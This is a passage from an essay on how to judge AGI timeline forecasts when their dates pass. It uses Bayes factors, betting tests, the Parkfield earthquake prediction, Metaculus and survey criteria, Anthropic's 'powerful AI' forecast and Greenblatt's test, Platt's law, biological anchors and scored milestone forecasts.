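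But the last column shows the disadvantage of a long tail. If AGI arrives in year 7, the evidence will favour the normal forecaster over the log-normal one by a Bayes factor of almost 5. Someone who spreads their probability so widely that no date would count much against them has little left for any particular year, and will score worse than anyone who was both more specific and right. I think the better answer to the sceptic is that the forecast has content because it can do worse than other forecasts.

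A critic also doesn't have to wait for the evidence to reach a threshold. The statistician Glenn Shafer argues for testing by betting instead of by small probabilities, which suits a forecast whose date keeps slipping. Suppose a sceptic bets one dollar, at the forecaster's own odds, that AGI will not arrive by the median date. If the median passes, the sceptic has two dollars, and bets both that the forecaster's new median will pass too. After five passed medians in a row, the sceptic has 32 dollars. If the forecaster's odds were right, the chance of this was only 1 in 32. This doesn't assume the misses are independent, because each new 50% already takes account of the earlier ones. The forecaster may move the median every time, but each one that passes adds one bit of evidence against them. After five passed medians, a forecaster who has kept to their original probability curve will have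 reached its 97th percentile date.

If there were no AGI by date t, the sceptic would have turned one dollar into 1 / S(t) dollars, as before. On Ord's split of Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, that would be $1.40 by January 2029, $2.70 by January 2033 and $4.20 by January 2037.

### "Right, but at the wrong time"

Tetlock also studied how the experts responded when their forecasts failed. Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences they used, including that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted outcome had almost happened, that they had been unlucky, and that the forecast was right but the timing was off.

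Tetlock compared how far the experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem required, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident. In the two-model example, the weight on the fast model should fall from 57% to 23%. A forecaster who moved like the average fox would stop at 37%. One who moved like the average hedgehog would stop at 51% and still think the fast model more likely than not.

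So an AGI forecaster who says that only the timing was wrong deserves suspicion, though the defence is sometimes legitimate. A forecaster who published the whole curve can fairly point to the half of the probability that fell after the median. Someone who said 90% by that date and now says "a little late" is making an excuse, because their forecast left only 10% for being late. Tetlock found that experts remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, so the defence should rest on the written curve rather than the forecaster's memory of it.

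How much a passed median counts also depends on what the forecaster claims to have been right about. If the idea was that AGI will come from scaling up present methods, a delay of two years may leave it mostly intact. Little remains of a claim that a certain trend would reach AGI on schedule, because that claim was mainly about timing. A forecaster who defends a missed date as a near miss also has to allow rivals the same defence. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs tended to claim near misses for themselves and deny them to people on the other side. Giving partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but only implausibly generous credit closed it.

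### The Parkfield earthquake

Seismologists faced nearly all of this at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast the next one for January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993) records that this was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council approved.

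Later accounts differ about when the window opened. USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994) gives 1983 in one of its charts, while LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* gives 1987. Both put its close around the start of 1993, though 5.2 years after January 1988 is the spring of that year. Since the interval was symmetrical, January 1988 was in effect the median date. Both that date and the spring of 1993 passed without the earthquake, which came on 28 September 2004 with a magnitude of 6.0, nearly 17 years after the median.

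Bakun and Lindh got such a narrow interval by leaving out the 1934 earthquake, which had come a decade too early for the pattern. In their model, strain builds up on the fault at a constant rate until it reaches a breaking point. Something might set off an earthquake early, as they thought had happened in 1934, but the model allowed for no late ones. They fitted a line through the other five dates, and the 95% came from how closely the line fitted. A note at the end of their paper warned that the interval meant very little with so few data. It also put the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 at 67% based on a separate analysis of long-term probabilities, and at 31% if earthquakes happened at random at the average rate.

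Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of 1934 ad hoc and thought a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for 1985 to 1992. How badly the forecast failed depends on which of these numbers one uses.

| Forecast | Chance of an earthquake by early 1993 | Chance of none | Bayes factor for the random-rate forecast once there was none |
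|---|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, main forecast | 95% | 5% | 14 |
| Bakun and Lindh, long-term probabilities | 67% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Savage | 60% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Random at the average rate | 31% | 69% | 1 |

The 95% forecast failed both by Cournot's principle and by comparison. The other two forecasts lost about as much as a forecaster loses when a median passes. In a second paper, *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) argued that the main forecast had failed even sooner. Everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not yet happened, so the forecasters should have put the whole 5% at the late end of the interval, which would have moved that end to October 1991.

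Jackson, a seismologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more lenient in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*. He wrote that the failure could support only weak conclusions, and that few scientists would drop a theory after one miss. That seems right for the broad idea that Parkfield earthquakes are fairly regular, but too lenient about the official forecast's 95% probability of an earthquake. By Jackson's figures, the official forecast gave a 5% chance of no earthquake in the ten-year window, while the random-rate forecast gave 63%, nearly 13 times as much. He also observed that most of the scientists involved had changed the model's parameters and kept the theory.

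A working group of the evaluation council reviewed the forecast for USGS, found it too simple a model, and concluded that the forecasters should have included the chance that the model was wrong. In the two-model calculation, putting half the weight on their model and half on the random rate would have given a 63% chance by early 1993, close to Savage's figure. The miss would then have been unremarkable, but it would still have cut the weight on their model from 50% to about 7%.

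The working group still wanted the monitoring to continue. It reported that newer estimates clustered around a 10% chance each year, the highest anyone had proposed for a specific place, and called it a misconception that the experiment had "failed" because a narrow window had closed. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, noted that the old model had already given 15% a year at the start of 1986 and would have given more by the time they wrote, because it treats an overdue earthquake as always about to happen. They switched to 10%, which cut the probabilities behind the public alerts by about a third.

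Michael and Jones still preferred models with some regularity to a purely random one, which would give 4% a year, because the 95% intervals of the regular models would not end until 2001 to 2003. Those dates also passed without the earthquake, which came about a year after the last of them. The whole wait from 1993 provides little evidence for a constant 10% a year over 4%. The chance of waiting until late September 2004 was about 29% at 10% a year and 62% at 4%, but the 10% forecast gave a higher chance to an earthquake at the end of the wait, so the Bayes factor is 1.2 in its favour.

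Bakun and Lindh could say that they had been right about the place, though not the timing. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that the rupture stayed within the expected stretch of fault, and that the instruments installed because of the forecast made it the best-recorded earthquake in the world up to then. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) concludes from those records that reliable short-term prediction was still out of reach, because the earthquake had given no obvious warning.

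The defence doesn't work for the model, because the model was a claim about timing. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake would not have vindicated the model even if it had come on time. It differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described, and their description was loose enough that some earthquake had a reasonable chance of matching it by luck. Jackson and Kagan add that seismologists have kept the underlying theory in use by adding adjustable parameters, which makes it harder to falsify.

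## How can anyone tell that the date has passed without AGI?

The calculations so far assume that someone can tell whether AGI had arrived by the median date. Seismographs could show whether an earthquake had struck Parkfield, but no instrument can do the same for AGI, and two people looking at the same AI system may disagree about whether it qualifies. A forecaster therefore needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing definitions, and treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

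### One name, several events

Metaculus, an online platform that pools public forecasts, has two AGI questions. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system, which has to be a single AI that can pass for human in a text conversation, work out what pronouns refer to in sentences that take common sense to understand, match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours' worth of play. In October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029.

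The harder question concerns a "general" system. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, build a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a large exam covering dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. The median forecast was 8 November 2030.

Neither question had resolved. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, counted three of the four "weakly general" tests as passed by AI, leaving only the Atari game. But he credited the three passes to three different OpenAI models, and the question requires one system to pass all four. The question could also stay open even if some system could pass, because somebody has to run the tests and announce the result, and AI companies may not care much about the Atari game.

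In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median of 14 October 2026, which has now passed. The question has written criteria, but the passing of that date is still little evidence about AGI, since the last criterion to be met may be a game that few people would have thought of as the test. Some people think Metaculus' harder question, on strong AGI, is too easy. On the play-money betting site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% yes, though only seven people had traded on it.

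The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI. It surveyed AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system exists.

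The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. That implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though people will repeat 2050 as the experts' median date. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, about halfway between its median, 2050, and its 75th percentile, 2065. That puts the experts' overall median around 2057. This is approximate because it treats the panel's typical answers as one person's forecast. If 2050 passes without AGI, that will be the outcome the experts thought more likely.

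A footnote to the same survey defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI better than nine professionals in ten, but worse than the best, could meet the first definition and fail the second. The panel's definition is harder to meet than Metaculus's in some ways but easier in others. An AI that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot hand might meet the panel's definition but not Metaculus's, which requires an AI to assemble a model car.

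The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It gives no definition of AGI and no probability. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, promises that each of its predictions has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and most of the other eight come much closer to meeting that standard. One is that a US state will pass a law making businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. The report grades its own predictions a year later, using "partial" for one that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Half of the ten it graded in 2026 were partials. "AGI 2027" has no specific condition, so the graders will have to decide in 2027 what it meant.

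### "AGI has arrived"

Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, forecasters whose median was later than 2026 were too cautious.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) noted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI itself had not officially declared AGI. His verdict was "proto-AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super-useful term" a year earlier.

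Even a numerical test can leave room for dispute. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Anyone who had set the AGI threshold at 90% would also have needed to specify the software. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

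### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has given a date that is now very close. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

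The date has changed from document to document. In Amodei's essay, powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer, and nobody can derive a median from that. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy, in which powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post about those recommendations stated that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had made a much weaker claim. The recommendations also stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

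Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined these wordings in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in late 2025. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50%, "could" sounded like perhaps 25% or more, and the sentence about the administration implied maybe 80% by January 2029. He judged about 50% by early 2027 to be the fairest reading. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

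Amodei has since given other ranges. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or "considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the same essay as asking readers to imagine the country of geniuses appearing in "~2027". *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, notes on a 2026 interview, records an estimate of one to three years and 90% confidence that powerful AI will arrive within a decade. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, hold for "a year or two longer", which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Amodei does not repeat or withdraw "late 2026 or early 2027" in any of these statements.

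By September 2026, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argues for gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach "critical levels of capability", so he evidently thought they had not reached them yet. The June forecast depends on progress continuing, so if he gets the slowdown, he can fairly say that its condition was not met. The March 2025 blog post stated no such condition.

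### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt turned Amodei's description into three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research of any given company, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

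If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as clearly false. He thought "early 2027" most naturally means the first four months of the year, and he allowed two more to be charitable. He thought the first ability was the easiest to judge, at least for people working inside AI companies.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the Bayes factor in his favour is 0.94 / 0.5, or about 1.9, assuming that Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 50% chance. A reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should then give Greenblatt's a 65% probability.

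| Anthropic's chance of powerful AI by early 2027 | Bayes factor for Greenblatt if it hasn't arrived | Bayes factor for Anthropic if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (a reading of "could") | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| 50% (Greenblatt's assumption) | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 80% (a strong reading of "we expect") | 4.7 | 13 |

A company that never states a probability for its forecast can choose one afterwards. If powerful AI arrives, it can take credit for a bold forecast of 80%. If not, it can say that it only ever meant 25%, which implies a 75% chance that powerful AI wouldn't arrive. Together, these claims would give the two outcomes a total probability of 155%, when it should be 100%.

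Greenblatt doesn't think a miss should count for much by itself, but he thinks it very important that the people who made the prediction admit it was false and update. These views are consistent because "powerful AI by early 2027" can turn out to be plainly false even if it was reasonable to give it a 50% probability. He also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

He wanted to judge sooner, so he worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic were right. To do this, he shortened the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. By September 2026, AI would make research engineers about five times as productive and would usually finish engineering tasks that take people many months. By December, it would have fully automated research engineering. He expected far slower progress himself. He extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by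 METR, a research group that tests AI systems. That trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours 80% of the time.

Progress has been faster than Greenblatt's extrapolation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, more than seven months ahead of that trend. But progress has probably been slower than the faster timeline. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites Anthropic's own index, on which Claude led 26% of the measured work on developing models in August, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still set and supervised the tasks, and Benaich wrote in October that nobody had yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. Claude's share rose so steeply in those six months that the August figure is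 a poor guide to the following June.

### Whose code?

Amodei made a related prediction in March 2025. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where it writes essentially all of it. The first deadline passed in September 2025 at the latest.

Greenblatt thought the 90% claim hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, lists the claim as missed, along with three of the four other forecasts it had settled by August 2026.

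Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their shared codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. For the whole world's code, 90% was much further away. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code "at major AI companies". That covers less than "the code" suggests, and "most" is less than the "essentially all" he had thought possible by about March. A defender can still say that he was describing companies like his own and was only a little early. The second half of the prediction can't fail, because it only said "may".

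A hit might not have been good evidence for powerful AI either. Greenblatt cites Anthropic employees who estimated that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, despite all the code it was writing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. The share of code written by AI is an attractive criterion because it is easy to measure, but it can approach 100% while people remain the bottleneck.

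### Disputed verdicts and secret models

The argument over powerful AI could go the same way. In July 2027, a defender of Anthropic might point to AI that proves famous theorems and works alone for days, while a critic might point to the people still supervising AI research. Both would be quoting Amodei's description accurately, because it lists many abilities without saying how many an AI must have. Greenblatt's test narrows the dispute, but if AI could do remote office work and not run AI research, the prediction would still be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Greenblatt also assumes that the geniuses can together replace all of a company's researchers. If Amodei only meant that an AI could replace any one researcher, the standard is easier to meet.

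A disputed verdict weakens the evidence more than one might expect. Take the reader who trusted Anthropic and Greenblatt equally, and so gave powerful AI a 28% chance of arriving, the average of 50% and 6%. If it clearly hasn't arrived, their trust in Greenblatt rises to 65%. If it clearly has, that falls to 11%. Suppose that after a long argument over definitions they are 72% sure that it hasn't. Their trust in Greenblatt should then be

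(0.72 × 65%) + (0.28 × 11%) = 50%

which is where it started. A moderate doubt about the verdict cancels the whole update, because a hit would have counted so much more heavily than a miss.

Secrecy could also delay the answer. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but did not say that it would release the system, so one that existed only inside a company would make the prediction true. It would not count for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which requires a commercially available system, or for Metaculus, which requires a public announcement. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society noted that, by OpenAI's account, the proposed proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only formalised and checked it. Governments can also restrict public access to models. In June 2026, a US directive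 barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, and according to Benaich the company suspended both for everyone until access returned on 1 July.

Greenblatt expects strong public evidence soon after powerful AI exists, either because a company releases it or something close to it, or because credible information gets out. If he is wrong about that, a lack of public evidence on 1 July 2027 will count for less. Suppose that powerful AI, if it existed by then, had a one in four chance of still being secret. The chance of seeing no public sign of it would be 62.5% on Anthropic's forecast (50% for no powerful AI plus 12.5% for a hidden one) and 95.5% on Greenblatt's. The Bayes factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, and would rise back towards 1.9 only as more months passed without any sign and a hidden system became less plausible.

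## Do AGI forecasts keep slipping?

Critics of AGI forecasts say that AGI is always about the same distance away, so each passed median is one more miss in a run that began in the 1960s. This is a better argument than any single missed date. Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, says that people tend to forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander explains that 30 years is appealing because it is soon enough to interest the audience, too far off for anyone to ask which line of research will get there, and probably late enough that the forecaster will have retired.

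If forecasters only pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, their median date should stay equally far away from one decade to the next, whatever happens in AI.

### Four old forecasts

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is a higher bar than AGI. His median date was the end of 2000 at the latest, and it passed without such a machine. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue of AI predictions, lists Good's as a forecast for 2000 and marks it incorrect. But if Good meant only a little over 50%, the miss could do little more than double the odds that his forecast was a bad one.

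Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a firmer forecast in the same year. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He gave no probability, but his wording suggests he was nearly certain. If he was 95% sure, the miss in 1985 could multiply the odds against his view by up to 20.

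In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey in which 63 respondents estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Their median answer was 50 years, or about 2023, which has also passed. The median is coarse because Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares his survey with ten made since 2005. Only two of the ten had a longer median wait, and 20 to 40 years was typical. The researchers of 1973 were apparently no more optimistic than their successors, and they were far more cautious than Simon.

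In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Because that range runs to 2030, the forecast has not yet missed.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

Four famous quotations are too few to establish a pattern. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for one in a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single "median", using the forecaster's 50% year if they gave one and the midpoint if they gave a range. Many forecasts were vaguer, such as "within thirty years", and he had to judge whether that meant a range or an end date.

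Many of the "medians" in this literature are analysts' interpretations of imprecise statements. Armstrong's rule turns Vinge's range into 2017, which has passed, although Vinge allowed until 2030. AI Impacts notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, even though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

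Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. So did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts favour that distance, which seems right, since two thirds of the expert predictions lay outside that range and experts often differed by 50 years. They found little support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

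Their most quoted conclusion was that expert predictions look just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake, which both men accept. The column they took to mean "this person is an expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. AI Impacts could replace the comparison only with its own rough sorting of the people into four groups. In Armstrong's chart of those groups, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

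The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw. Only 15 predictions had failed by 2012, and a prediction can fail only once its date has come, so predictions with short horizons fail first. Suppose that forecasters made equal numbers of 10-, 20- and 30-year predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, all of the 10-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are then 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the whole set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two look the same and inferred that recent predictions resemble old ones, but this result implies that they differ.

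AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions, after cutting the dataset to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by one person within ten years. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AGI a very similar number of years away, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave was only 0.13, which gives the critics some support. However, most of the predictions were made within about 20 years of one another, so there was little time for a trend to show. The six made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts adds that similar waits don't prove that forecasters ignored the evidence, because a coherent forecast that gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, also keeps the same wait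 as time passes.

### Who makes the predictions

People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it make most of the predictions. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in AI Impacts' dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. The median date was 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the other AI researchers. Expertise may explain some of that gap, but AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection explains part of it, and that pooled predictions are probably too early by something like decades.

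People who volunteer predictions in public may also be bolder than those who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* finds that public statements give earlier dates than surveys do, by less than a decade. A critic who collects famous quotations is therefore drawing mostly on optimistic forecasts, and mostly on the shortest of those, because they have had time to fail.

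### Since 2020 the dates have mostly moved earlier

The table shows how three median forecasts have moved. The earlier Metaculus figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4's release. The last row gives AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

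| Median for | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | | 2050 | Oct 2042 | Jan 2026 | Sep 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | | | mid-2057 | Oct 2031 | Nov 2030 |
| Every task (AI researchers) | 2061 | | 2060 | 2047 | |

These forecasts don't follow Platt's law, which holds that predictions always put AI about 30 years away. In 2020 the Metaculus forecasters were about 30 years from their median for weakly general AI, and in October 2026 they were 11 months from it. For the harder question, the wait fell from 35 years to four. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that researchers' expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 38 and then, in a single year, to 24, when 2,778 of them answered in October 2023. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed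 since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median also moved earlier, from perhaps 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020.

Critics are right about the forecasts for weakly general AI in the table. The 2023 median, January 2026, has passed, and so has the October 2026 median that Metaculus showed in late 2024. Between 2023 and October 2026, the median moved 20 months later in roughly three and a half years, or about half a year per year. The median of a uniform forecast would move later at that rate with no news at all. But the news in those years was not neutral, and the median for the harder question moved almost a year earlier over the same period.

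### Biological anchors

The best-documented case of a date moving earlier is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the computing capacity of the human brain and the total computation animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. She then projected when a developer would be able to afford that much computation, and the median came out around 2050.

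Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the expected growth in "effective" computation with the actual growth. Cotra calculated this growth by multiplying together the growth in spending on computation, the fall in its price, and algorithmic progress, which is the yearly gain in what researchers can get out of the same computation. She and Tom Davidson, who later extended the model, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold per year according to Epoch AI. A trillion-fold increase (12 orders of magnitude) takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate.

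Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She lowered this to about 1.3, partly because she thought a narrow, well-measured task would overstate the trend. The actual gain at the frontier was threefold a year. She had written in the report that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress estimate.

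When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the biological anchors model in 2025, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Platt's law can't explain these revisions, because they came from measurements, but they don't prove that 2030 is right. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind forecasts, which assume that enough work and money will produce AI, from insight forecasts, which assume that somebody must first have a new idea. Grind forecasts are much easier to do well, but only if work and money are all that AGI needs. Biological anchors is almost purely a grind model. Faster growth in computation brings its date forward but doesn't test that assumption.

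Cotra's original median hasn't passed, and AGI may arrive before it does. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that many forecasters now favour. If AGI arrives around 2030, her forecast will have been too late, an error that critics who count passed medians would miss.

### Scoring the steps along the way

Armstrong and Sotala noted that experts do well at tasks where they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get almost none. The nearest substitute is feedback on forecasts of intermediate milestones.

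In the survey behind the table, AI researchers also forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay. Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, as should happen with good medians. He was impressed until he graded the 2022 answers. By then nine milestones had been met, all earlier than the new medians, and eight of them fell outside the respondents' 90% intervals. Some had been met before the researchers answered. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027.

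The median milestone date had moved back three years in the six years between the surveys. Alexander places that halfway between a fixed calendar date and Platt's law. The drift would be unremarkable if nothing had happened in between, but AI had been advancing quickly, so the dates should have been moving closer. (Only 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so for the most part this was a new group giving the same answers, and not individuals refusing to budge.)

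In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts argued in teams over four months in 2022 and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasiveness. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. The question combined tests from both of Metaculus's AGI questions, and Hadshar ranks it between the two in difficulty. Metaculus forecasters now put those two at 2027 and 2030. The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance of advanced AI before 2035, which Metaculus forecasters now think is more likely than not.

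The 2060 figure is also fragile. The superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey without rewards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has an equally profound effect on the economy. No one can yet score these long-range forecasts.

Forecasts with shorter horizons can be scored. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded his own forecasts and those of a panel that included experts, superforecasters and the public.

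| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
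| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

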